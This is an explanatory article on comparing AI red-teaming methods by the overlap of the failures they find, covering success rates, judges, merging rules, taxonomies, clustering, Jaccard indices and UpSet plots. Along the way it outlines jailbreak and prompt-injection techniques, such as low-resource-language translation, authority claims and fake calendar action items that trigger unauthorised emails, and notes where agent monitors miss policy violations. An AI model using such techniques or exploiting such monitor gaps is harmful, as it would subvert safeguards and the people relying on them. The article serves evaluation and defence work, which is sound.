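# Measuring the overlap between failures found by different red-teaming methods

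## What is compared when red-teaming methods are compared

Red teaming means attacking a system on purpose to find out how it fails. When the system is an AI model, the attack is usually a piece of text. It may be a request phrased so that a chatbot helps with something its developer trained it to refuse, or an instruction in a web page that an AI agent (a model that can use tools such as a browser) reads and obeys. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes red teaming as something either people or automated systems can do. AI companies red-team their own models, and outside groups red-team them too.

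There are many ways to red-team an AI system. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 228 exercises and methods, 38 of them manual and 190 automated. A tester who already uses one method and is considering adding another needs to know whether the second would find new failures or mostly the same ones. The usual way of reporting results does not show this overlap.

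### The parts of a red-teaming run

A red-teaming method is an automated or human procedure that searches for inputs on which a system, called the target, fails. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari, 2026) divides an automated run into three components: an attack model writes the inputs, the target responds to them, and a judge decides whether each response is unsafe. The judge is often another language model, but it can also be a person or a simple program that counts an attack as successful when the response contains no refusal phrases.

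A finding is one input, with its output, that the judge has marked as failing. Many findings are near-copies. Ten rewordings of a request that all exploit one weakness make ten findings, but the developer has only one weakness to repair. Comparisons should therefore count failures, where a failure is all the findings that show the same weakness, merged into one. A method's failure set is all the distinct failures it finds within a stated budget.

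Once each method has a failure set, the sets can be compared with ordinary set operations. An exclusive discovery is a failure that only one method found. Shared coverage is the set of failures that two or more methods found, and union coverage is the set that at least one method found. On a fixed list of test items, union coverage can also be reported as a percentage of the list.

### Kinds of method

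Human testers write attacks by hand and adapt them as they learn how the target behaves. Fixed prompt suites send the same prepared inputs to every target, which makes results easy to compare but limits the test to what the suite's creators anticipated. In search guided by a language model, a second model writes an input, reads the target's reply and tries again. PAIR, a widely used method of this kind, refines its attacks step by step, while TAP explores a branching tree of them. *Learning to Coordinate* (2026) lists such searches alongside older automated ones, including genetic search, which creates new prompts from promising ones, and gradient optimisation, which needs access to a model's internals.

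Reinforcement learning trains the attacking model itself to produce the inputs that earn the most reward. In *TriPlay-RL* (2026), the reward combines the judge's score of the target's response with a penalty for attacks that lack diversity. Quality-diversity search keeps an archive with one slot for each type of attack and tries to fill every slot with the strongest attack it can find. *Quality-Diversity Evolution for Discovering Diverse Vulnerabilities in LLM Safety* (2026) is a recent example.

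These designs give some reason to expect different failure sets. *AutoPI* (2026) points out that a search rewarded only for success keeps returning to what has already worked. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Wei, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar effect in its own system, which searched the open-weight model GPT-OSS-20B for failures in six categories. With all its constraints in force, the search found 47 validated failures across all six categories. Without the requirement to cover every category, it still found 44, but in only two categories.

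### Why success rates leave the question open

The standard measure in this field is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of test items on which a method makes the target fail. Each item is normally a goal, such as one harmful request from a list. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, stress that the name is misleading because the rate is the share of goals that at least one attack achieved, not the share of attacks that worked. The rate also doesn't show which goals were achieved.

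Suppose methods X and Y are tried on the same ten requests and each succeeds on six. Both have a success rate of 60%, regardless of which requests they succeed on. If Y succeeds on the same six requests as X, it adds nothing, and the two together cover 60%. If Y succeeds on the four that X missed and on two that X also succeeded on, they cover 100%.

If two methods have success rates *a* and *b* on the same items, their union coverage, the share of items on which at least one succeeds, can lie anywhere from the larger of *a* and *b* up to *a* + *b*, capped at 100%. A request that is easy for one method is often easy for others, so statistical independence is a poor default assumption. It would put the union coverage of two 60% methods at 84%, since both would miss 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% of the items. The method with the higher success rate is also not always the better one to add. If the first method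 succeeds on 60% of items, a second method at 60% may add nothing, while one at 30% may add 30 percentage points.

Raw counts also don't show overlap. Wei and colleagues gave several methods the same query budget on GPT-OSS-20B. Random prompts yielded 5 validated failures, three human experts 12, attack templates 18, an automated attacker called AdvPrompter 23, and their own system 47. These totals don't establish that the human experts are redundant. Together, the experts and the system found between 47 distinct failures, if the system found all of the experts' 12, and 59, a quarter more, if it found none of them. The breakdown by category doesn't narrow this range, because the system found more failures than the experts in all six categories.

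Success and variety can also pull apart in practice. *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026) reports on 400 runs in which language models tried to break into the same deliberately vulnerable computer system. Gemini Flash-Lite fully succeeded in 85% of its runs. GPT-4o-mini managed 56%, but it took 98 different paths in 100 runs, which makes it the more useful of the two for someone who wants to map the ways in. (A path is not yet a failure in the sense above, since several paths may pass through one hole.)

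The ranking of defences can also depend on whether they are compared by attack success rate or by unique vulnerabilities removed. *AutoPI* compared safeguards against prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in material an agent reads. PI-Guard lowered the success rate most, but it removed 12.5% of the unique vulnerabilities, while MELON removed 18.8%.

### What a comparison has to hold fixed

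Kaur (2026) argues in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that the rate at which a test finds harm depends not only on the model but also on the procedure for eliciting harm, the scoring rule, the threat model and the sampling protocol. Changing any of these changes the rate, even when the model stays the same. A comparison of methods is meant to vary only the procedure, so it must at least keep the target version, the judge, the counting unit and the budget the same.

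The target version is hard to keep constant. It includes the settings around the model, such as its system prompt, sampling temperature and tools. Companies also often change deployed models without telling users, according to the research that *Silent Updates* (2026) reviews. In *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026), eight runs on a dated version of GPT-4o in May 2026 showed a strong effect of the evaluator on an agent's preferences, but eight identical runs on the same named version in June showed none. The only plausible explanation the paper offers is a silent update. If method A runs in May and method B in June, some of the failures that only A found may be ones the developer fixed in between. Alternating the methods on the same days reduces this risk, and running an open-weight model on the tester's own machine removes it.

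Judges can reach very different verdicts on the same attack. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, ran eight attack methods against three models on 50 harmful requests. One method translates the request into languages with little training data, such as Zulu or Scots Gaelic. It succeeded in 144 of 150 cases when the judge only looked for refusal phrases, and in 4 of 150 when a language model applied a detailed rubric. This was partly because the target sometimes just translated the request back into English, as in 31 of the 50 responses they reviewed from one model.

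Even when one judge scores every method, it may err more often on one method's outputs. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest that attacks that use gibberish strings may provoke incoherent responses that judges mistake for harmful ones. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) describes the risk that large budgets lead to more false alarms, since a method that generates many candidates gives the judge more chances to be wrong.

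Failures that a judge misses distort the measured overlap between methods. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) compared automated judges with human majority votes on 596 responses. Three general-purpose language models, used as judges, caught between 6% and 65% of the responses that people had labelled harmful. Suppose that two methods each trigger the same failure once, and that the judge catches each instance independently with probability 0.65, the best of these rates. It catches both instances with probability 0.65 × 0.65, about 42%, and exactly one with probability 2 × 0.65 × 0.35, about 46%. A failure that both methods triggered is then more likely to be recorded as found by only one method than as shared.

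Two logs of failures are also comparable only if they use the same counting unit. A list of requests on which the target failed has no meaningful intersection with a list of underlying weaknesses. Even when the unit is the same, the methods may have made different numbers of attempts per entry. Chouldechova and colleagues re-examined a published comparison in which Generation Exploitation scored 89% and GCG scored 31%. Both figures counted requests, but GCG had one final response per request, while Generation Exploitation sampled 392 and kept the one that scored as most harmful. If a request draws a harmful answer only 1% of the time, the probability of getting at least one in 392 independent tries is 1 − 0.99³⁹², or about 98%.

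The last factor is the sample budget, the amount of testing allowed. He, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Fair ASR*, re-ran 11 attack methods with equal numbers of calls to the target and found that the rankings changed with the number of calls. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with five calls per request, TAP had a success rate of 60.5% and Best-of-N, which sends randomly altered versions of the request, had 43.5%. With 100 calls, Best-of-N led by 96.0% to 91.5%. Unequal budgets also distort overlap counts, because failures that the method with the smaller budget would have found with more queries appear unique to the other method.

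Testers can measure the budget in queries, tokens, money or time, and the choice can affect how methods rank. He et al. chose calls to the target model because every method without access to the model's internals has to make them and anyone can count them. ReNeLLM did best on this measure, averaging 3.9 target calls per request, but it made heavy use of its own attacking model, so it might rank lower if the budget were measured in money.

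A red-teaming method includes the people who run it and the instructions given, so a comparison should report both. Bengio and colleagues list the red team's composition, its instructions, the number of attack rounds and the target's access to tools among the factors that can significantly change outcomes, including which risks the exercise covers. Feffer and colleagues tested the effect of instructions while keeping the attacking model and search algorithm the same. Attacks succeeded 21.7% of the time when the instructions contained worked examples and 14.4% when they did not, though other differences between the instruction templates may account for part of that gap. Two teams that both report using PAIR may in effect be using different methods if their instructions differ.

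### A worked example

In this invented example, methods A, B and C each get 1,000 queries on the same version of one target, with the same judge and the same rule for merging findings. The target has ten failures, f1 to f10. Each cell gives a method's time-to-discovery for a failure, meaning the query on which the method first found it. "Never" means the method did not find the failure within 1,000 queries.

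| Failure | Method A | Method B | Method C |
|---|---|---|---|
| f1 | 10 | 40 | 200 |
| f2 | 25 | 90 | never |
| f3 | 60 | never | 150 |
| f4 | 120 | 300 | never |
| f5 | 400 | never | never |
| f6 | 800 | 600 | never |
| f7 | never | 700 | never |
| f8 | never | never | 350 |
| f9 | never | never | 900 |
| f10 | never | never | never |

In a real exercise, nobody would see the last row, so the testers would have a list of nine failures and no sign of a tenth. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio et al.) makes the general point that failing to identify a risk does not show that the risk is low, because bugs often escape detection, especially when a red team has limited access or resources.

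A clean test result is weaker evidence against a rare failure than against a common one. Kaur considers a test of 520 independent prompts that produces no harmful output. This result cuts the odds that the target causes harm once in 100 prompts, rather than once in 200, to about 7% of their earlier value. When the rates compared are one in 1,000 and one in 2,000, the odds fall only to 77% of their earlier value, so the result is very weak evidence against the higher rate.

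## Deciding when two findings are the same failure

The worked example assumed a rule for merging findings into failures. Testers have to choose this rule, and their choice can decide the result. If every distinct prompt counts as a failure, two methods will share almost nothing, because they rarely produce the same text. If the only failure is "the target did something unsafe", any two methods that succeed at all will overlap completely. Published work uses four kinds of unit between these extremes: an item on a fixed list, a cell in a taxonomy, a cell in a behaviour grid, and a cluster of similar failures.

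### Items on a fixed list

The simplest unit for counting failures is the test item. In AgentDojo, a benchmark that gives agents tools in simulated settings such as a bank, each item pairs a user task with an attacker's goal. A pair counts as one failure no matter how many injections achieve the goal. The overlap between two methods is then the set of pairs on which both succeeded, and finding it doesn't require judging whether two attacks are similar.

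*AutoPI* compares three systems by which of the 41 attack scenarios in IPI Arena each one broke. The AutoPI system, which works through a taxonomy of injection techniques, broke 14, including two that neither rival broke. The rivals, PIMiner and Climbing the Hill (CtH), broke 16 and 15.

Knowing which items a target failed doesn't tell us why it failed them. It may fail hundreds of items because of one weakness, or have several weaknesses that could each make it fail the same item. On AgentDojo, CtH succeeded on about twice as many items as AutoPI's broadest configuration, but over 99% of CtH's successes contained a claim of authority. A target that learned to distrust such claims might resist many of these attacks at once. A fixed list of items also can't record failures outside it, which particularly disadvantages human testers and other open-ended methods.

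### Cells in a taxonomy

A taxonomy sorts failures by named characteristics. *ASPIRE* (He, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated system that looks for prompt-injection vulnerabilities in agents. The paper counts all successful tests with the same consequence, method and environment as one vulnerability, and a single success is enough to count it. An example is an unauthorised email (the consequence) that results from a fake action item (the method) in a calendar event (the environment). AutoPI uses the same one-success rule for the cells of its own taxonomy.

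Counting triples can reverse a ranking by success rate. A version of ASPIRE that only followed up its initial ideas had a higher success rate than one that only explored new possibilities (45.5% versus 40.0%), but it found fewer triples (24 versus 81). The full system, which does both, found 96.

Those 96 triples involve 43 consequences but only six injection methods. The defence MELON removed 18.8% of the triples but left all six methods working, so a count of methods alone would show no effect.

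AutoPI's taxonomy, PIAtlas, classifies injections by how the attacker constructs the text. Its six classes divide into 34 techniques, which divide into 132 sub-techniques. Claude Opus 5.5 labeled each successful injection three times, in separate sessions, without seeing which method had produced it. A label counted if it appeared in at least two of the three sessions.

Blind labelling matters because a method's record of which technique it used can be wrong. AutoPI works through a taxonomy, instructing its attacking model to use specific sub-techniques. Only 97 of the 132 labelled successes from this process showed the requested sub-technique, so testers who relied on the instructions would have mislabelled more than a quarter of them.

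Taxonomies have three weaknesses as counting units:

- One finding can occupy several cells. AutoPI's sweep injections carried 2.1 sub-technique labels on average, while those of the rival systems carried five or six. A method that packs many techniques into one message gets credit for all of them, including any that made no difference.
- A taxonomy can favour the method that uses it. AutoPI writes its attacks from PIAtlas, so its developers also measured variety without the taxonomy, by comparing numerical representations of the texts. AutoPI and PIMiner were nearly level on one such measure, and PIMiner led on another. AutoPI led on both when the comparison left out scenarios that the benchmark's stock injection could already break.
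- Categories may not match across methods. ASPIRE invents new consequences as it searches. Its instructions forbid synonyms of consequences already on its list, but a second method with its own list could still give the same consequence another name. One shared failure would then appear as two exclusive ones. Either all methods need the same list, or one labeller has to classify everybody's findings.

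### Cells in a behaviour grid

A behaviour grid replaces named categories with numerical scales. *Manifold of Failure* (Munshi, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) uses two scales from 0 to 1, one for how indirectly a prompt makes its request and one for how much authority it claims. A language model scores each prompt on both. Each scale has 25 steps, which gives 625 cells. Each cell keeps only the prompt that drew the worst response, and the cell counts as a failure if that response scores above 0.5 on any of ten kinds of harm.

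Both scales measure the wording of the prompt, not the type of harm, so two direct requests that claim no authority share a cell even if one produces malware and the other encourages self-harm. The grid can also split near-copies. Each step is 0.04 wide, so a prompt that scores 0.39 for indirectness and a slight rewording that scores 0.41 land in different cells. If one method found the first prompt and another found the second, each would count as an exclusive discovery. A small scoring error by the language model can have the same effect.

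Munshi and colleagues gave several methods 15,000 queries each on Llama-3-8B. Their own search found 370 failing cells, PAIR found 291 and TAP found 255. With 625 cells in total, their search and PAIR could share anywhere from 36 failing cells (370 + 291 − 625) to 291. The published row for GCG must contain an error, since it lists 173 failing cells although GCG filled only 45.

The grid does make a proper comparison easy. The same researchers compared the cells for pairs of target models and found Jaccard indices from 0.48 to 0.69. The Jaccard index is the number of cells in both sets divided by the number in at least one. The calculation would work equally well for pairs of methods.

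### Clusters of similar failures

Lists, taxonomies and grids impose their units on the failures, whereas clustering derives the units from the failures themselves. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *PROBELLM*, describe a complete procedure. Their system, ProbeLLM, looks for wrong answers to questions with known right answers, so it tests reliability more than safety. Its merging steps could work for unsafe outputs too, provided that something can stand in for the right answer:

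1. GPT-5.2 compares the target's answer with the correct one and describes the error in words.
2. An embedding model turns the question and the error description, joined together, into a list of numbers. Similar texts get similar numbers. If the model saw only the question, failures would tend to group by topic and not by what went wrong.
3. HDBSCAN, a clustering algorithm, groups failures that lie close together. It works out the number of clusters itself and sets isolated failures aside as noise.
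4. A language model reads typical failures from each cluster, plus some from its edge and similar questions that the target got right. It then describes the weakness that the failures share.

To compare ProbeLLM with existing benchmarks, Huang and colleagues pooled equal numbers of failures from the two sources and clustered the pool. Their Venn diagram shows clusters as shared if they contain failures from both sources and exclusive if they contain failures from only one. Pooling gives both sources the same set of clusters, and using equal numbers keeps a source from appearing in more clusters just because it has more failures.

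Counted by source, ProbeLLM's failures formed more and smaller clusters on all four targets:

| Target | Clusters, ProbeLLM | Clusters, benchmarks | Average size, ProbeLLM | Average size, benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 19 | 4 | 12.6 | 60.3 |
| Ministral-14B | 18 | 6 | 10.6 | 25.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11 | 2 | 13.6 | 114.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 10 | 4 | 10.8 | 30.3 |

On Llama-3.1-8B, each source has about 240 failures in clusters, so sample size doesn't explain the difference. In the pooled comparison, a small fraction of the clusters overlapped, and many contained only failures from ProbeLLM.

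The rule for shared clusters is generous, since a cluster needs only one failure from the second source to count as shared. A cluster with 30 failures from one source and one from the other counts the same as an even split. Publishing the number of failures from each source in each cluster would help.

Noise, meaning the cases that clustering leaves outside any cluster, is a bigger difficulty. On Llama-3.1-8B, HDBSCAN labeled as noise 37.0% of ProbeLLM's cases, 60.9% of those from AutoDetect, an earlier weakness-finding system, and 77.2% of PAIR's. Suppose PAIR produces 100 findings and 77 are noise. If testers count each of these as a separate failure, PAIR gains 77 exclusive discoveries that it wouldn't have if they discarded the noise. Discarding noise also removes rare failures. With a minimum cluster size of three, a failure that appears only twice can't form a cluster, however serious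 it is.

The clusters also depend on the algorithm's settings. Huang and colleagues tried five values for each of two HDBSCAN settings. They measured how often each pair of failures shared a cluster across all the combinations, counting only pairs that at least one combination had clustered together. The average was between 55% and 82%, depending on the target. They regard this as stable, but it makes an overlap count substantially uncertain, because a pair that splits may turn one shared failure into two exclusive ones. Testers can redraw the Venn diagram under several settings and report the range.

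Human checks gave better results. Annotators saw four failures from one cluster and one from another, and picked out the odd one 93% of the time, compared with 20% by guessing. But the odd one may sometimes have stood out because of its topic, so this is weaker evidence that each cluster has a single cause.

Automatic merging can leave many duplicates, even when the evidence is much clearer than a chatbot's reply. Fuzzing tests software by feeding it huge numbers of generated inputs and watching for crashes. In *On the Reliability of Coverage-Based Fuzzer Benchmarking*, Böhme, Szekeres and Metzman (2022) collected 341,595 bug reports. Software merged crashes of the same type that occurred at the same place in the program, which left 409 groups. Two professional engineers then reviewed the groups by hand and reduced them to 235 distinct bugs, so the automatic count was 74% too high.

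### How the level of detail changes the overlap

Suppose two methods, P and Q, attack the same target, and a taxonomy has two classes. Class I contains techniques 1 and 2, and class II contains techniques 3 and 4. Letters mark sub-techniques. P succeeds with 1a, 1b, 2a, 3a and 3b, and Q succeeds with 1c, 2a, 2b, 3c and 4a.

| Unit | Found by P | Found by Q | Shared | Only P | Only Q | Jaccard index |
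|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sub-technique | 5 | 5 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 0.11 |
| Technique | 3 | 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Class | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |

The findings are the same in every row. Counted by sub-technique, the methods look complementary, and counted by class, one of them looks redundant.

When the levels nest like this, moving to a coarser one cannot increase the number of exclusive discoveries. If P is the only method that succeeds in a class, everything it found there is also exclusive to P at the finer levels. The Jaccard index usually rises as the units get coarser, but it can fall. If two methods share 1a and 1b and one of them also finds 3a, the index is 2/3 by sub-technique and 1/2 by technique.

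AutoPI's results on AgentDojo, with Qwen3.6-35B as the target, show the same pattern in real data. AutoPI's broadest configuration succeeded with all six classes, as did its three rivals combined, so neither side had an exclusive class. AutoPI covered 31 techniques and the rivals covered 28. They shared 25, with six exclusive to AutoPI and three to the rivals, which gives a Jaccard index of 25/34, or 0.74. AutoPI covered 78 sub-techniques and the rivals 63, so at least 15 were exclusive to AutoPI.

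Finer units also bring more labelling errors. The average agreement between AutoPI's three readings, measured with the Jaccard index, was 0.96 for classes, 0.90 for techniques and 0.84 for sub-techniques. Some discoveries that appear exclusive to one method at the sub-technique level may therefore be shared ones that were labelled inconsistently.

A comparison should report overlap at two or three levels and state before the run which one is the main result. The level at which the developer would make repairs is a sensible choice. Comparisons of software scanners need the same caution, because the number of vulnerabilities that only the commercial tool Snyk finds changes with the matching rule.

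### False positives look like exclusive discoveries

When a judge mistakes a harmless output for a failure, the error usually adds to the exclusive count. Two methods send different inputs and get different outputs, so the judge's mistakes rarely fall on the same unit. Suppose two methods each find 20 real failures, 15 of them shared. Together they find 25 failures, 10 of them exclusive, and the Jaccard index is 0.60. If the judge adds five false failures to each list and none coincide, the total rises to 35, the exclusive count doubles to 20, and the index falls to 0.43.

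False positives coincide more often on a fixed list, but still not very often. If neither method succeeds on any of 100 items, and the judge wrongly reports success 10% of the time, independently for each method, then on average one item will appear as shared (100 × 0.1 × 0.1) and 18 as exclusive (2 × 100 × 0.1 × 0.9). Errors coincide more often when the item itself causes them. If a request has a harmless answer that looks dangerous, the judge may err for both methods, which inflates shared coverage.

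Even when the judge is right, a wrong reference answer makes a correct response look like a failure. In the human review of ProbeLLM, annotators agreed with all of the automated judge's verdicts they checked, but accepted only about 94% of the reference answers as correct. Suppose 6 of 100 questions have wrong reference answers and the target appears to fail on 36. If all six are among the 36, one in six recorded failures is false.

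The one-success rule makes taxonomies especially sensitive to false positives, because a single one can fill a cell. To guard against this, ASPIRE uses fixed rules rather than a language model to decide whether the harmful consequence occurred, for instance whether the agent called the relevant tool and the expected side effect followed. It confirms a vulnerability only if the consequence occurred and the record of the run links it to the injected text. ASPIRE then tries to reproduce the vulnerabilities it has confirmed.

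Testers should reproduce findings from every method before counting them. Running the same input again shows whether the target fails repeatedly, and sending the original output to a second judge or a person can reveal a consistent mistake by the first judge. If a judge raises false alarms at random 10% of the time, requiring a failure to recur in both of two reruns lets through only 1% of harmless cases, but it also rejects three quarters of the real failures that occur half the time. Publishing how often each finding recurred lets readers apply their own threshold. Some failures will still be found by only one method because of luck, and repeat runs of a single method can help estimate how many.

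### Why coverage is not a count of failures

Merging failures is laborious. Fuzzing researchers often use an easier measure, code coverage, which is the amount of a program's code that the test inputs execute. They reason that a fuzzer can't find a bug in code it never runs.

Böhme and colleagues tested this proxy with ten fuzzers on 24 programs, running each combination 20 times for 23 hours each. Code coverage had a very strong positive correlation with the number of bugs found. But ranking the fuzzers by coverage often gave a different order from ranking them by bugs found. Even when two fuzzers had statistically significant differences on both measures, the one that covered more code found fewer bugs in 10% to 15% of programs.

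Part of the disagreement may come from the bug counts. *In Bugs We Trust?* (Madadi, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measured how consistently a benchmark ranks the same fuzzers, which it calls concordance. The researchers split a set of test programs into random halves, ranked the fuzzers on each half, and averaged the correlation between the two rankings over many splits. Rankings by code coverage agreed strongly, but rankings by number of bugs agreed only weakly on FuzzBench, Google's benchmarking platform, and moderately on Magma, a benchmark designed for counting bugs.

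On FuzzBench, coverage on one half of the programs predicted the bug ranking on the other half better than bug counts did. On Magma, coverage and bug counts predicted it about equally well. Coverage probably did better on FuzzBench because bugs are rare, so a few lucky finds can change the ranking. Red-teaming comparisons that count a handful of failures on one or two targets may well be just as unstable. In that case, coverage can be a steadier guide to which method is generally stronger, but it can't identify the failures that two methods share, since both may run the same code and trigger different bugs in it.

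Munshi and colleagues also report a version of this proxy for red teaming, counting the grid cells each method reached whether or not the target failed there. On GPT-OSS-20B, PAIR reached more cells than their own search (395 versus 227), but its cells included half as many failures (73 versus 146). On GPT-5-Mini, their search reached 72% of the grid without finding any failures.

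## Counting exclusive and shared failures

After merging, the data fit in a table with one row per failure, one column per method, and a yes or no in each cell. In the worked example, a cell is a yes if the method found the failure within 1,000 queries. Method A found six failures (f1 to f6), B found five (f1, f2, f4, f6 and f7) and C found four (f1, f3, f8 and f9). These sets depend on the query budget.

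### The basic counts

The union contains nine failures, f1 to f9. Four are exclusive. Only A found f5, only B found f7, and only C found f8 and f9. The other five are shared. All three methods found f1, A and B both found f2, f4 and f6, and A and C both found f3.

Method C found the fewest failures but has the largest number of exclusive ones. A tester who dropped Method C because of its low total would lose two failures, while dropping Method A, which has the highest total, would lose one.

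An exclusive count depends on which methods are compared. Without C, f3 would also have been exclusive to A. Adding a method can lower the exclusive counts of the others but never raise them, so a method tends to look more distinctive when compared with two weak methods than with ten strong ones.

The Jaccard index divides the number of failures that two methods, A and B, both found by the number that at least one of them found. Containment divides the number of shared failures by the number that one method found, so the containment of B in A is the share of B's failures that A also found.

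| Pair | Both found | At least one found | Jaccard index | Share of the first method's failures that the second found | Share of the second method's failures that the first found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 4 | 7 | 4/7 = 0.57 | 4/6 = 67% | 4/5 = 80% |
| A and C | 2 | 8 | 2/8 = 0.25 | 2/6 = 33% | 2/4 = 50% |
| B and C | 1 | 8 | 1/8 = 0.13 | 1/5 = 20% | 1/4 = 25% |

Unlike the Jaccard index, containment depends on the direction of the comparison. The last column is the relevant one for someone who already runs A and is considering adding B. It shows that A has found 80% of B's failures, so only one in five of B's failures would be new.

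A fixed list also reveals the items that every method missed. *Secrets That Survive Everything* (Gorijala, 2026) tested nine scanners that look for leaked passwords and access keys in web applications. Together, the scanners found 167 of 194 known credentials (86.1%) and missed the other 27.

### Venn diagrams and UpSet plots

A Venn diagram shows each failure set as a circle, with a count in each region. For methods A, B and C it has seven regions: three for failures found by only one method, three for failures found by exactly two, and one for failures found by all three. There are 2ⁿ − 1 possible combinations of *n* methods, or 15 for four methods and 511 for nine. Four circles can't be arranged to show all 15 regions.

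UpSet plots replace the circles of a Venn diagram with a grid. Each method has a row, and each combination of methods has a column, with dots marking the methods in that combination. A bar above each column shows how many failures those methods and no others found. Columns usually run from the largest count to the smallest, and the plot can leave out empty ones. Bars beside the rows show each method's total.

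Data from Huang (2026), in *Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance*, can serve as an example. Huang took 456 recorded runs in which an AI agent handled simulated customer-service tasks for a telecoms company, and applied four checks to each run:

- The outcome check, which belongs to the benchmark, tests whether the agent reached the expected result. It flagged 231 runs.
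- The rule checker tests the run against 19 rules taken from the company's policy and troubleshooting guide. It flagged 338.
- The support check looks for certain actions and claims that the agent's own observations don't justify, such as selling extra data to a customer whose allowance has not run out. It flagged 117.
- The monitor is a statistical model trained to predict which runs will fail the outcome check. It flagged 183.

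These checks inspect existing runs and do not attack the agent, but the overlap counts work the same way. Huang's published totals, pairwise overlaps, exclusive counts and union are enough to calculate the size of each of the 15 combinations. The table is an UpSet plot turned on its side, with the seven largest combinations as rows.

| Rule checker | Outcome check | Monitor | Support check | Runs |
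|---|---|---|---|---|
| ● | ● | ● | | 102 |
| ● | | | | 95 |
| ● | | | ● | 54 |
| | ● | ● | | 41 |
| ● | ● | | | 35 |
| ● | ● | | ● | 23 |
| ● | ● | ● | ● | 18 |
| | | | *all other combinations* | 39 |

Together, the methods flagged 407 runs. The rule checker alone flagged 95 of these, far more than the outcome check (7), the monitor (6) or the support check (5) flagged alone.

The counting unit here is the run, so two checks can flag the same run without finding the same failure. For example, the rule checker may flag a run because the agent skipped a required step, while the outcome check flags it because the customer's phone still doesn't work. A single very broad criterion can also remove almost all of the other methods' exclusive discoveries. Huang left out a twentieth rule, about message format, because the agent broke it in 452 of the 456 runs. If the rule checker had included it,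 the other three checks could have had at most four exclusive runs between them.

### Why the indices depend on set sizes

The Jaccard index of two sets can't exceed the size of the smaller divided by the size of the larger. For A and C the maximum is 4/6, or 0.67, even if A found everything that C found. A low value can therefore mean that two methods find different failures or just that one finds many more.

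High success rates raise the Jaccard index. If two methods each succeed on 90 of 100 items, they must share at least 80 of them, so the index is at least 0.80. They may share none if each succeeds on only 10.

Containment favours large sets. *FinGREAT* (Mehra, Routledge and colleagues, 2026) asked language models to extract passages about certain accounting relationships from company filings, and compared the results with those of three commercial models. One of these, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, extracted 4,061 passages. Ministral 3 14B recovered 78% of them, more than any other open-weight model, but it extracted 19,983 passages. Gemma 4 31B extracted 7,534 and recovered 69%. The Jaccard index, which falls as the number of unmatched passages rises, was 0.15 for Ministral and 0.32 for Gemma. Similarly, a red-teaming method that reports very many failures will contain much of what any other method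 finds.

Mehra and colleagues also had 44 models classify 483 passages, and compared the sets of passages that the models got wrong. They warn that the overlap depends on the error rates, so pairs with equal accuracy are the most informative. For example, going by reported accuracy, the weakest model got 440 passages wrong and the strongest got 35 wrong. Even if the weakest model also got all 35 of those wrong, the Jaccard index would be only 0.08. Yet 440 passages picked at random would contain 91% of the 35 on average. The set sizes alone would therefore make the two models' failures look almost unrelated by the Jaccard index, and almost redundant by the share of the smaller set that falls within the larger.

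Comparing pairs with equal failure counts avoids this problem. Two versions of the Qwen model, both 84.1% accurate, made 77 errors each and shared 60 of them, for a Jaccard index of 0.64. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, both 92.8% accurate, made 35 errors each and shared 27, for an index of 0.63. Two red-teaming methods rarely find the same number of failures, but testers can often equalize the counts by stopping the more productive method once it has found as many as the other. The methods then have different budgets, so this comparison should supplement the equal-budget one.

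### Comparing the overlap with chance

Another way to allow for set sizes is to calculate the overlap that two independent methods would have. If there are *N* possible failures, and one method's success on a failure has no bearing on the other's, the expected number of shared failures is the product of the two set sizes divided by *N*. In the worked example, where *N* is ten:

| Pair | Expected shared failures | Observed |
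|---|---|---|
| A and B | 6 × 5 / 10 = 3 | 4 |
| A and C | 6 × 4 / 10 = 2.4 | 2 |
| B and C | 5 × 4 / 10 = 2 | 1 |

A and B overlap slightly more than they would if the methods were independent, and B and C overlap slightly less. But these counts are too small to support a conclusion. If B's five failures were drawn at random from the ten, B would share four or more with A 26% of the time.

With larger sets, comparing the overlap with what chance would produce can distinguish pairs that have nearly the same Jaccard index. The two Qwen models share 60 errors, about five times the 12 or so expected by chance (77 × 77 / 483). Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra share 27, nearly eleven times the 2.5 expected by chance. The two pairs' Jaccard indices differ by only 0.01.

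Huang applies this reference to all six pairs of checks. The rule checker's overlaps are close to the expected numbers: 102 runs against an expected 87 with the support check, 131 against 136 with the monitor, and 178 against 171 with the outcome check. The support check overlaps less than expected with the outcome check (46 against 59) and with the monitor (30 against 47).

The exception is the monitor and the outcome check, which share 161 runs, compared with an expected 93. Huang attributes this to the monitor having learned from the outcome check's verdicts, which means their agreement isn't independent confirmation. The monitor also learned to miss what the outcome check misses. It caught none of the 30 runs in which the agent restored a phone line after reading that the contract had ended, but a version trained on that violation caught 22. Attack methods that train against the same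 judge could overlap for a similar reason, since each learns what that judge rewards.

Huang presents the expected numbers as a point of reference, not a significance test. The 456 runs are four attempts at each of 114 tasks, and attempts at the same task tend to resemble each other, so the data contain less information than 456 independent runs would.

Two methods can overlap more than expected without working alike. Suppose half of 100 items are easy and half are hard, and each method succeeds on 90% of the easy items and 10% of the hard ones, independently of the other. Each method succeeds on 50 items, so the formula predicts 25 shared successes. The actual average is 41 (50 × 0.81 + 50 × 0.01), because both methods do well on the easy half. Calculating the expected overlap separately for easy and hard items would remove the discrepancy, if testers judge difficulty without using these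 two methods' results.

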